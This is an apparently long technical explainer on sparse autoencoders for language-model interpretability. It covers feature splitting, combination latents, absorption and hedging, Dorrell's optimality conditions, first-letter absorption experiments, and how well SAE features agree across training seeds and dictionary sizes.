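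| | Separate latents | Combination latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents needed | 6 | 9 |
| Active latents per input (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activation values (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Loss at λ = 0.1, with exact reconstruction | 0.200 | 0.141 |

The activation for a blue square is the sum of the blue and square directions. These have length 1 and are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the sum has length √2, or about 1.41. Separate blue and square latents reconstruct it with an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. A "blue square" latent points along the diagonal and needs a single activation of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact before shrinkage, which lowers the loss slightly, to 0.195 for the separate latents and 0.139 for the "blue square" latent.

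An ordinary encoder can compute the combination code. The encoder for "blue square" adds the projections onto blue and square, subtracts 1 and multiplies by √2. The result is 1.41 for a blue square and zero or negative for the other eight inputs, so the ReLU sets the latent to zero on all eight.

The nine-latent code has a lower L1 penalty but contains no new information, since we can work out the colour and shape from the active latent, and vice versa. Choosing one of nine equally likely combinations takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, the same as choosing one of three colours and one of three shapes. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes evaluating SAEs by description length, partly in the hope of reducing undesirable feature splitting. The L1 penalty instead measures total latent activation, which can fall while the number of bits stays the same.

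The combination code loses the latent for blue, so what blue squares and blue circles share appears only in the overlap between their decoder directions. If red triangles never occurred in training, a latent for them would not reduce the larger SAE's training loss, while the smaller SAE could still reconstruct them from "red" and "triangle".

Using one latent for a combination of features lowers the sparsity penalty more when the combination has more features. *k* features at right angles add *k* to the penalty with separate latents and √*k* with a combined one. But representing combinations takes far more latents. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, there are 200 features and 10,000 colour-shape pairs, so a dictionary must be large to hold most of the pairs.

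Adding latents can reduce the sparsity penalty even after every combination has one. Suppose blue has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5. Using separate latents gives a penalty of 1.5. Using the diagonal latent at 0.71 and the blue latent at 0.5 lowers it to 1.21, and a new latent pointing exactly at this mixture lowers it to 1.12. A dictionary with enough room can therefore reduce the loss by learning several "blue square" latents for different proportions of the same two features.

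### Common combinations and rare features

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says the incentive arises when two factors, such as colour and shape, often occur together. Leask and colleagues say it exists even if the features are independent. Both are right, because a latent for blue squares saves the same amount on each blue square, however common blue squares are. How often a combination occurs determines how much its latent saves over the whole dataset, and so which combinations get a latent first.

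A common combination can also displace a rare feature, as Till (2024) argues in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*. He considers a dictionary with three latents and a network with three features, two of them common and one rare. The dictionary could have one latent per feature, or it could ignore the rare feature and use its latents for the first common feature alone, the second alone, and both together.

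In the colour example, a latent for "both" lowers the loss by 0.056 each time the two features occur together. Leaving out a rare feature of strength 1 raises the loss by about 0.90 each time it occurs. The combination is therefore the better use of a latent if it is more than about 16 times as common as the rare feature. At λ = 0.01, it would have to be about 170 times as common. Many pairs of features in text differ in frequency by more than that. This may be partly why large dictionaries still lack latents for some London boroughs, though nobody has shown that combinations took their place.

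Till thought a penalty on overlapping decoder directions might help. In a quick test reported in the comments on his post, such a penalty lowered the reconstruction score of an 8,192-latent SAE from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0. That loss is tolerable, but the test doesn't show that the resulting latents are closer to the network's features.

### Do small SAEs learn combinations?

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the argument in a toy network with two sets of two features. Every input contained one feature from each set, all four pairs were equally common, and the network compressed the inputs into two dimensions. The SAEs mostly learned the pairs. In one group of five training runs where the two features always had equal strength, only one run found any original feature. The SAEs learned the pairs more cleanly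 when the strengths varied independently. When 75% of inputs contained just one feature, the SAEs found the original features more often, but not reliably.

Commenters objected that the SAEs may have given the right answer. With equal strengths, the network's activations lie at the four corners of a square, and the original feature directions point at the midpoints of its sides. The SAE is trained only on the corners, so nothing in its data marks the original directions as the true ones. Describing the corners with the diagonals also gives a lower sparsity penalty, again 1.41 instead of 2. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs are probably the more natural description of this dataset. Their toy model is also a special case because it has as many pairs as features, so learning the pairs takes no extra latents. They expect SAEs to recover the original features when the sets are larger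 and each pair is rare.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) reports the opposite result in a toy experiment, where an SAE with exactly four latents recovered all four features. The features occurred independently, one in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. Any two of the rarer features therefore appeared together in only 0.25% of inputs, and the SAE had no spare latent to represent a pair.

Levinson's controls are the best evidence from a real language model that the objective matters. The correlation between latents' firing fell steadily as he strengthened his penalty on decomposable directions. Training the second autoencoder alongside the main one with the penalty set to zero had no systematic effect, so the extra network did not cause the drop. His SAEs used BatchTopK, which has no L1 term but still creates an incentive to combine features, because a combination latent uses one of the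 limited active slots where separate latents would use two.

### Which latents can stay separate?

A dictionary of a given size may be stable even if a larger one could do better. William Dorrell's *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives a condition that latents must satisfy at any local optimum, meaning a dictionary that no small change can improve. Dorrell ignores the encoder and assumes that each input gets the best possible code. He writes the penalty as 2λ times the L1 norm, so from here on λ is half the coefficient used above.

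To derive the condition, we slightly change latent *d* by mixing in the activity of another latent, *j*. If their decoder directions overlap, *d* can take over part of *j*'s contribution to the reconstruction. But activations can't be negative, so the change can't push *d* below zero on inputs where it was off. Whether the change improves the training objective therefore depends on the angle between the two directions and on *j*'s activity on inputs where *d* is off.

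To state this exactly, divide each latent's activation values by their average over the dataset. The rescaled activity *u* is zero when the latent is off and averages 1 overall. For every latent *d*, a local optimum requires

$$1-\cos\boldsymbol{\theta}_d \;\in\; \text{convex hull}\left\{\,\mathbf{u}^{[i]} \;:\; f_d^{[i]} = 0\,\right\}$$

The left side is a list with one entry for each latent in the dictionary, computed from the cosine between its decoder direction and *d*'s. The right side has the rescaled activities of the whole dictionary on every input *i* where *d* is off. The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages. Dorrell's main version subtracts 1 from both sides, which leaves the negative cosines on the left and mean-centred activity on the right.

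With two latents, the hull is an interval, and 1 − cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest values of *u* that one latent takes while the other is off. Suppose two independent features each occur in 10% of inputs, always with strength 1. Each feature's average strength is 0.1, so *u* is 10 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. While one feature is absent, the other can be present or absent, so the interval runs from 0 to 10. Since 1 − cos θ is always between 0 and 2, the condition holds at every angle, and separate latents for the two features are stable.

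The condition depends on the range of activity more than on correlation. If the two features occur together in 9% of inputs and each occurs alone in another 1%, they are strongly correlated, but the interval still runs from 0 to 10. Two things can break it:

- If the features are never absent together, the interval no longer starts at 0, and closely aligned directions become unstable.
- If one feature occurs only when the other does, as "Labrador" does with "dog", the interval for "Labrador" while "dog" is off shrinks to the single point 0, and only identical directions would pass.

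Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on data of the first kind, with either independent or correlated features, and varied the angle between the feature directions. The latents mixed the features noticeably only where the condition predicted they would.

A small dictionary can have stable latents for blue and square, even if blue squares are common, provided each also occurs without the other. These latents may still change when the dictionary grows, because the condition only rules out improvements from small changes to existing latents, and adding a latent improves the training objective in a different way.

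### The limit of a very wide dictionary

Dorrell derives a separate test for whether adding a latent can lower the loss. At a local optimum, it can if the reconstruction error for at least one input is longer than λ. If no error is longer than λ, the dictionary is globally optimal, and adding more latents would not improve it.

A blue square coded with two latents fails this test. Because of shrinkage, each latent falls short by λ, and the two shortfalls are at right angles, so the error has length 1.41λ. Adding a "blue square" latent reduces the error to λ. The same happens with any two different directions, even if they are not at right angles. At an optimum, the error has a component of exactly λ along the direction of every active latent. A vector of length λ has a component of λ only along its own direction, so if two latents with different directions are active, the error must be longer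 than λ.

With unlimited latents, an optimal dictionary has at most one active latent per input. One way to do this is to give every datapoint its own latent, pointing from the decoder bias to that datapoint. This minimizes the loss, but it makes the dictionary a list of the training data. In the discussion of Till's post, one commenter calls this maximal feature splitting and notes that it discards all the structure in the data.

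Some datasets need fewer latents than datapoints. If several inputs lie on the same ray, a half-line starting at the bias, one latent can represent them all by taking different values. For example, if blue squares of every brightness lay on one ray, a single latent would be enough for them. The number of latents needed therefore depends on the position of the bias. For a very small λ, the bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data. The bias settled at the centre, and only four latents were ever active, one for each arm.

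In one dimension there are only two directions, so two latents are always enough. If more than half of the data is at one extreme, such as zero, the bias moves there and one latent is enough. A variable that is rarely zero needs one latent for each direction, which may explain why latents that fire on 10 to 50% of tokens in SAEs for Gemma 2 come in pairs with opposite decoder directions.

Inputs within a distance λ of the bias need no latent, because the penalty for encoding them would outweigh the improvement in reconstruction. An input at a greater distance *r* gets a latent with the value *r* − λ. A stronger penalty widens the region in which the dictionary represents no detail and reduces the number of rays it needs.

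Beyond that region, however, the penalty sets no minimum difference in direction. Consider an input at distance *r* from the bias, coded by a single latent whose direction misses it by a small angle φ. Giving the input its own latent lowers its loss by about

$$r\,(r-\lambda)\,\varphi^2$$

This gain is positive for any angle above zero once *r* exceeds λ, although halving the angle cuts it to a quarter. The theory therefore predicts ever smaller returns from a larger dictionary, but no size at which splitting stops because the dictionary has captured all the real distinctions. For data with many different directions, splitting stops close to one latent per datapoint. Experiments have to determine whether SAEs level off earlier in practice.

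One response is to penalize each latent that is used. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a third term to the loss, the largest value that each dictionary entry takes across the data, summed over all entries. An unused entry adds nothing to this term, while an entry used even once must lower the other terms by more than it adds here. In the colour example, the new term is 6 for the separate latents and 12.7 for the nine combinations. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, a combination latent used for a single input would add 1.41 to the new term and reduce the L1 penalty by only 0.059, so giving each datapoint its own latent no longer lowers the loss.

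But the penalty applies once, while the saving recurs with every input. After about 115 coloured shapes, the latents for the nine combinations give a lower total again. Such a penalty removes latents for rare combinations, but it would have to grow with the dataset to remove those for common ones too.

### Tests on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on the residual stream entering layer 8. The test used about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the dataset used in training. Around 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of these tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million, again without a violation.

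The pairwise test is fairly easy to pass. For a latent that fires on one token in 200, *u* is about 200 in a typical active case, and the test never requires more than 2. A single token on which *j* fires and *d* does not can be enough. In effect, the result shows that no common latent in this SAE fires only on tokens where another latent also fires. Dorrell also ran a stricter test on the 25 latents that came closest to failing, comparing them with groups of up to 100 others at once. On OpenWebText, all 25 passed.

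To show that failure is possible, Dorrell applied the same SAE, unchanged, to other layers of GPT-2.

| Layer | Variance left unexplained, relative to the total | Pairs violating the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (used in training) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

Violations become more common farther from layer 8, but they are still very rare among the 14 million pairs, and a few latents account for most of them. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 violations involve the same latent. This latent fires on 6 to 38% of tokens near the start of a text at layer 8, depending on the position, but on all of them at layer 6. So at layer 6, any latent that is active only near the start of a text fires only on tokens where this one also fires.

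Changing the text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One latent responds to French words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia it fires so widely that a latent for grammatical words like "as" never fires without it. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces in prose fires whenever a latent that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary text does. The latents in these pairs almost never fire together on the SAE's training data, so the SAE did not learn them as hierarchies. Checking for such violations could be an easy way to detect that a dictionary doesn't suit the data.

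A related check tests whether a dictionary has left out a pattern that an optimal dictionary would have included. Dorrell ran it on five dictionaries for layer 8, with 768 to 24,576 latents, and all five passed on OpenWebText. Passing therefore doesn't identify a correct dictionary size, because dictionaries with quite different latents can each be consistent with the objective at their own size. On code, the largest dictionary was borderline, with four latents over the limit by 1 to 5%, while the 768-latent dictionary had 18 violations, the worst by a factor of 1.9.

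Dorrell's figures also suggest how far this SAE is from the wide limit. The length below which extra latents stop helping, λ, is about 3% of an activation's distance from the mean. With 14% of the variance unexplained, a typical reconstruction error is about 37% of that distance (√0.14 ≈ 0.37), or around 12 times λ. On this theory, features would still split much further in dictionaries larger than this one, which has 24,576 latents.

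These tests all check necessary conditions, so a violation proves that a dictionary isn't optimal for the data, but a dictionary can pass and still be far from optimal. Dorrell only partly tested groups of latents, and the theory covers the L1 objective, not TopK or JumpReLU.

A more serious gap is that this argument ignores the encoder. A standard SAE computes its code in one pass, and that code is guaranteed to match the ideal code only in special cases, such as when all decoder directions are at right angles, which in GPT-2 Small is possible for at most 768 latents. Till makes a related point about SAEs wide enough to have one latent per datapoint. A latent meant for an activation of length 1 needs a threshold below 1. If its encoder direction matches that activation's direction, an activation of length 2 at an angle of 45 degrees projects to 1.41 and also makes the latent fire. Many latents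 would then fire on each input, and the SAE would lose the sparsity that justified having one latent per datapoint. A real encoder may therefore stop features from splitting well before the objective would.

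## Why do broad features go missing or develop gaps?

The blue and square features in the previous section could each occur without the other. Many properties of text instead form hierarchies, where a narrow feature (the child) occurs only when a broad one (the parent) does. For example, labradors are one of many breeds of dog. For such pairs, an SAE tends to lose the broad latent or learn one with gaps, even if the network represents both features.

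### Dogs and labradors

Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have perpendicular feature directions of length 1. A labrador's activation is the sum of the two directions, and any other dog's is the "dog" direction alone. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both fire on a labrador. But the "labrador" latent never fires while the "dog" latent is off, which violates the optimality condition from the previous section.

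The two ways to remove the overlap are splitting and absorption. Splitting replaces the "dog" latent with one latent per breed, each pointing along "dog" plus what is particular to that breed. Absorption keeps the "dog" latent but changes when it fires. The "labrador" latent's decoder direction becomes the diagonal between the two features, so it can reconstruct a labrador by itself, and the "dog" latent stays off for labradors. Dorrell treats absorption as a special case of splitting, in which the broad latent comes to mean "a dog of any breed without its own latent".

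We can calculate what absorption saves. The probabilities below come from a toy experiment in *A is for Absorption*, and we assume exact reconstruction for the activations.

| Input | Probability | Separate latents (dog, labrador) | Absorption (dog, labrador) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | 0.75 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Another dog | 0.20 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Labrador | 0.05 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| **Expected L0** | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
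| **Expected L1** | | 0.30 | 0.271 |

If a dog of another breed appears with probability *q* and a labrador with probability *r*, absorption lowers expected L0 from *q* + 2*r* to *q* + *r*, and expected L1 from *q* + 2*r* to *q* + √2*r*. Reconstruction is equally good either way, so even a very weak sparsity penalty favours absorption.

Training can also get there gradually. Let δ be the amount of the "dog" direction mixed into the "labrador" latent, from 0 for separate latents to 1 for full absorption. With decoder directions fixed at length 1, the L1 for a labrador is

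$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41, so there is no intermediate point at which to stop. The encoder isn't an obstacle either. If the "dog" latent's encoder subtracts the "labrador" direction from the "dog" direction, it returns 1 for other dogs and 0 for labradors.

SAEs trained on toy data with these probabilities learned exactly this pattern. A BatchTopK SAE did so too in a larger toy model.

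Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied, its latent still fired at 0.22 on an input where both features had strength 1, compared with 1.00 when the parent occurred alone. The child's latent adds the two directions in a fixed proportion, and the parent's latent supplies the remainder. In another run, 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, so the hierarchy was no longer strict, but the parent's latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present. A near-hierarchy can therefore weaken a broad latent, even though it satisfies the optimality condition.

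Broad latents can disappear even when the features have no hierarchy. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data with two features, each a round cluster of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents, for penalty weights up to about 7. Makelov and colleagues also found that GPT-2 Small's representation of a binary property of word position was spread over at least ten latents, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no evident theme.

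### The first-letter experiment

In 2024, *A is for Absorption* looked for gaps in the SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B, using an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. Each prompt gave some words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply, as in "dog has the first letter:". The researchers recorded the activation on the new word and trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to predict the letter. They then looked for the latent closest to each letter's probe in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

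None of the SAEs matched the probes. At low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. At high L0, they caught more words but also fired on many wrong ones.

One SAE has a latent that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for "short" and its variants fires instead. The narrower latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

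To check whether the model uses that contribution, the researchers set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the S direction from that latent and repeated the test, the effect was no longer significant. The model had therefore been getting the first letter from the S component of the "short" latent.

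They turned this case into a measurement with three steps:

1. Find the latents for a letter, starting with the best one and adding another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases caught. This step prevents ordinary splitting from counting as a gap, for example where an SAE has separate latents for capital and lower-case L.
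2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. Estimate the effect of removing each latent that does fire. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. It was higher in the wider SAEs and at lower L0, as the calculation above suggests, since a wider dictionary has latents for more children. The rate varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs for small Qwen and Llama models, including TopK SAEs.

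These rates are probably too low because the measurement misses words on which the main latent fires weakly and words where several latents share the absorbed direction. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the word itself has little effect.

### Later measurements

The first-letter test is still in use. *Tree SAE* (2026) keeps the 0.03 threshold for splitting but counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts and measures absorption as a fraction. When the main latents supply less of the probe direction than the activation contains, the metric measures how much the other latents contribute. It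 captures partial absorption and doesn't depend on the layer, but it no longer checks whether the model uses the absorbed direction.

A controlled evaluation from September 2026 uses "absorption" for nearly the reverse problem. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study when a single parent latent replaces the latents for its children. In their model, each active child adds a shared direction of length 1 and a specific direction of length α. All these directions are at right angles. With *k* active children and a penalty λ for each active latent, the two codes they compare have these costs:

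- One latent per child reconstructs the activation exactly and costs λ*k*.
- One parent latent loses the specific directions and costs λ + α²*k*.

The parent latent is therefore at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.33 with four. With only one active child, the parent latent saves nothing, so it is never the better option.

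The formula is exact only for the choice between these two codes. With enough latents, a dictionary could have one for each combination of children, like the "blue square" latent. Such a latent would reconstruct the activation exactly with a loss of only λ, which is lower than the loss of either code. The theorem therefore applies only to dictionaries too small to have a latent for each combination.

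The other propositions are weaker. One shows that a parent latent combined with latents for some of the specific directions can't beat both codes at the same λ, assuming those latents match active children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues present the other two, which need further assumptions, as a hypothesis and a heuristic. The proposition that Matryoshka training lowers the threshold to α² assumes that the smallest nested dictionary learns the parent direction. The one for archetypal SAEs, whose decoder directions must be weighted averages of training activations, assumes that each child's latent picks up a certain amount of the other children's directions.

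In simulations of its own model, the formula predicted the crossover, where the parent latent becomes the better option, to within 15% in all 30 settings. But this check calculates the same two quantities as the theorem, so it mostly confirms that using the most common number of active children is a good approximation. A better test used trained TopK SAEs, where the crossover was within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings.

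The researchers tested the theory on real activations, using SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The theory predicts a negative correlation between a family's estimated threshold and the degree to which the SAE favours the parent. They registered the method of the first test in advance and required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They traced this to differences in family size and developed a new measure that compares decoder directions. After settling on the method using one set of families, they applied it to new ones and found correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce these correlations.

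This is reasonable evidence that the decoder directions reflect real word families, though it comes from one small model, and the two layers needed different definitions of the parent direction. It doesn't show that the parent has a distinct role, because adding a parent direction to the activations raised the model's score for the parent category by exactly as much as adding a child direction. It also doesn't explain the gaps in the first-letter latents, which the researchers acknowledge their threshold doesn't predict.

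### Feature hedging

Absorption can't happen in a dictionary too small to give "labrador" its own latent, but the "dog" latent may still point in the wrong direction. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes this to the reconstruction error.

Take the same probabilities as before, with only one latent. If it points exactly along "dog", the squared error is 0 for other dogs and 1 for labradors, so the expected error is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Tilting the latent towards "labrador" makes it slightly wrong for other dogs but much better for labradors. If the latent has the same direction in its encoder and decoder, the best tilt is about 13 degrees. The squared error is then 0.053 for other dogs and 0.553 for labradors, and the expected error is

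$$0.20 \times 0.053 + 0.05 \times 0.553 \approx 0.038$$

The resulting direction contains 0.24 units of "labrador" for each unit of "dog". When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on features with these probabilities, they found a ratio of about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder. A stronger L1 penalty did not correct the tilt toward "labrador", because the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as an untilted one would.

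Dorrell reaches the same conclusion from the optimality conditions. If a dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent, an optimal "dog" latent must include some of the "labrador" direction.

Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other, and again a stronger penalty doesn't help. If they tend to occur together but can each occur alone, a strong enough penalty can prevent hedging, because a latent that included part of the second feature would also fire on some inputs that contain only that feature. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features correctly in each of these cases.

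Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continuing to train both the enlarged SAE and an unmodified copy. If the old latents contained parts of the features that the new latents learned, those parts should move to the new latents, shifting the old decoder directions. One new latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

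One measure of hedging is the average shift along the new decoder directions minus the shift along random directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, this measure fell steeply as the dictionary grew but never reached zero. L0 affected it much less. Random directions are a weak baseline, because trained latents point where activations vary and would pick up more of any ordinary drift between training runs. The fall with dictionary size is therefore better evidence of hedging than the small amount left in the widest SAE.

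### Why a wider dictionary doesn't fix both

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Does "labrador" have its own latent? | Yes | No |
| Cause | Sparsity pressure | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | A hierarchy, or nearly one | Any correlation |
| "Dog" latent's activation on another dog | 1 | 0.97 |
| "Dog" latent's activation on a labrador | 0 | 1.20 |
| "Dog" latent's decoder direction | Correct | Tilted towards "labrador" |
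| Effect of a wider dictionary | Usually worse | Usually better |

In this example, giving "labrador" its own latent corrects the "dog" latent's decoder direction but stops the "dog" latent from firing on labradors. A real dictionary can have hedging (the tilted direction) and absorption (the gaps) at once, because it has latents for some child features and not others. A "dog" latent might have gaps for common breeds that have their own latents while still being tilted towards rare breeds that don't. Matryoshka training, a proposed remedy for absorption, can make hedging worse because its inner dictionaries are small.

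Absorption changes a latent's encoder and decoder in different ways, while hedging changes both in the same way. We would therefore expect hedging to leave the encoder and decoder directions highly similar. This undermines an argument in *HiPACE*, which rules out hedging because these directions have a median cosine similarity of 0.94 in its latents.

### Using one latent as a detector

Absorption matters most to someone who relies on a single latent to find every case of something. Suppose a collection of texts mentions dogs 10,000 times, a linear probe detects 9,500 of the mentions, and the absorption rate for "dog" is 10%. The rate is a share of the probe's correct detections, so the number of mentions missed because of absorption is

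$$0.10 \times 9{,}500 = 950$$

The 10% is only an illustration, and 950 is the minimum total missed. The latent may also miss cases where it fires too weakly to cross the detector's threshold, where several narrower latents share the absorbed direction, or where the probe fails too. If "dog" has split into several broad latents, a detector that uses only one of them will also miss the cases that belong to the others. F1 scores don't determine how many cases a latent misses. The S latent that misses "short" has an F1 score of 0.81, which is compatible with any recall from about 68% to 100%.

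The estimate also assumes that the texts resemble the data used to measure the rate. The first-letter rates were measured on words from the model's vocabulary and don't reflect how often each word occurs in ordinary text. In the labrador example, the detector misses 20% of dogs when one dog in five is a labrador, but 60% if three in five are. Checking several mentions in the same text may not help much. If each mention had an independent 20% chance of being missed, the detector would miss all five mentions in a text about once in 3,000 texts, but it always misses all five if they are all of labradors.

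Requiring several latents to fire together would only make the gaps larger. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that each added latent can only shrink the set of inputs on which all of them fire. Filling the gaps requires the opposite rule, in which the detector responds if either the "dog" or the "labrador" latent fires. But applying this rule requires finding the absorbing latents, and the first-letter experiment did this with the help of a labelled probe, which was already a better detector than the latents.

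## Does any dictionary size give a stable set of features?

Widening a dictionary usually reduces hedging but makes absorption worse, so it would help to know whether the latents stop changing at some size. Testing this requires comparing dictionaries of different sizes, with pairs of the same size as a control. Same-size dictionaries can also differ because training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In Leask and colleagues' same-size comparison of SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, 94% of latents had a match, but the share has been far lower for other SAEs.

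### Same size, different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

They paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. When they trained seven more SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

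Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic description predicted well when it would fire. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, often in foreign-language text. So a single training run can miss interpretable latents that another run finds.

Agreement rose with longer training but fell as the dictionary grew or more latents were active. In an SAE with 131,072 latents for Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". They suggest treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a list of the features the model uses.

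Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Position*. They argue that the field should prioritize consistency between training runs, and that high consistency is already achievable. They also use the Hungarian algorithm, but only on decoder directions, and report the average similarity of all the pairs, ignoring sign. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, scored 0.80.

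That 0.80 is an average similarity, while the 42% is a share of latents, and an average gives partial credit for bad matches. Suppose shared latents have an average similarity of 0.95 and all others 0.30. With 42% shared, the average would be

$$0.42 \times 0.95 + 0.58 \times 0.30 \approx 0.57$$

About 77% would have to be shared to reach 0.80. The choice of measure therefore explains only part of the difference, and Song and colleagues' SAEs probably agreed more. In their more detailed figures, 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58.

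Their dictionaries were also half the size and were trained on activations from a different part of the model. More importantly, Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each SAE design and kept the most consistent one, so their result shows what tuning for consistency can achieve. Paulo and Belrose's result shows how much SAEs can disagree without that tuning.

The two papers also report opposite results on which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse, partly because their L1 SAEs had many rarely active latents, which matched poorly. In their TopK SAEs, the average similarity ranged from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent.

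### Is there a size at which seeds agree?

Song and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Suppose every activation is an exact combination of at most *k* dictionary entries, and no two such combinations give the same activation. With enough varied examples, only one dictionary then fits the data, apart from the order and scaling of its entries. The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of

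$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples, where *m* is the dictionary size. For 16,384 latents with only three active at a time, that is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ examples. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but SAEs for language models also leave reconstruction error, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

In simulations with known features, agreement between SAEs depends on dictionary size. TopK SAEs with 16 latents for 16 features recovered them almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true directions. In a larger simulation, SAEs with 160 latents for 80 features still matched the true features well (0.95) but agreed less with one another (0.77), because the spare latents gave each run several ways to represent the same feature. SAEs with 80 latents for 800 features did worse on both measures (0.75 and 0.60).

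This suggests increasing the dictionary size until agreement peaks, but features in language differ enormously in how often they occur. When Song and colleagues simulated such differences, a group of features ten times as common as another received about 25 times as many latents. A single dictionary can then have too many latents for common features and too few for rare ones, so no size is right for both.

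*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a peak in real models. It measured how often each latent reappears in SAEs trained from other seeds, again requiring a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. A latent counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table gives the percentage of unstable latents in some of the paper's TopK SAEs.

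| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9 | 16.1 | 8.8 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The effect of size depends on the model and the layer. Part of the variation could come from undertraining, since the larger dictionaries received no more data than the smaller ones. But more data probably wouldn't remove all the instability. When the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8%.

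### What do unstable latents represent?

On average, an unstable latent in GPT-2 contributes less to the reconstruction than a stable one. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Many unstable latents respond to spelling, and the word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

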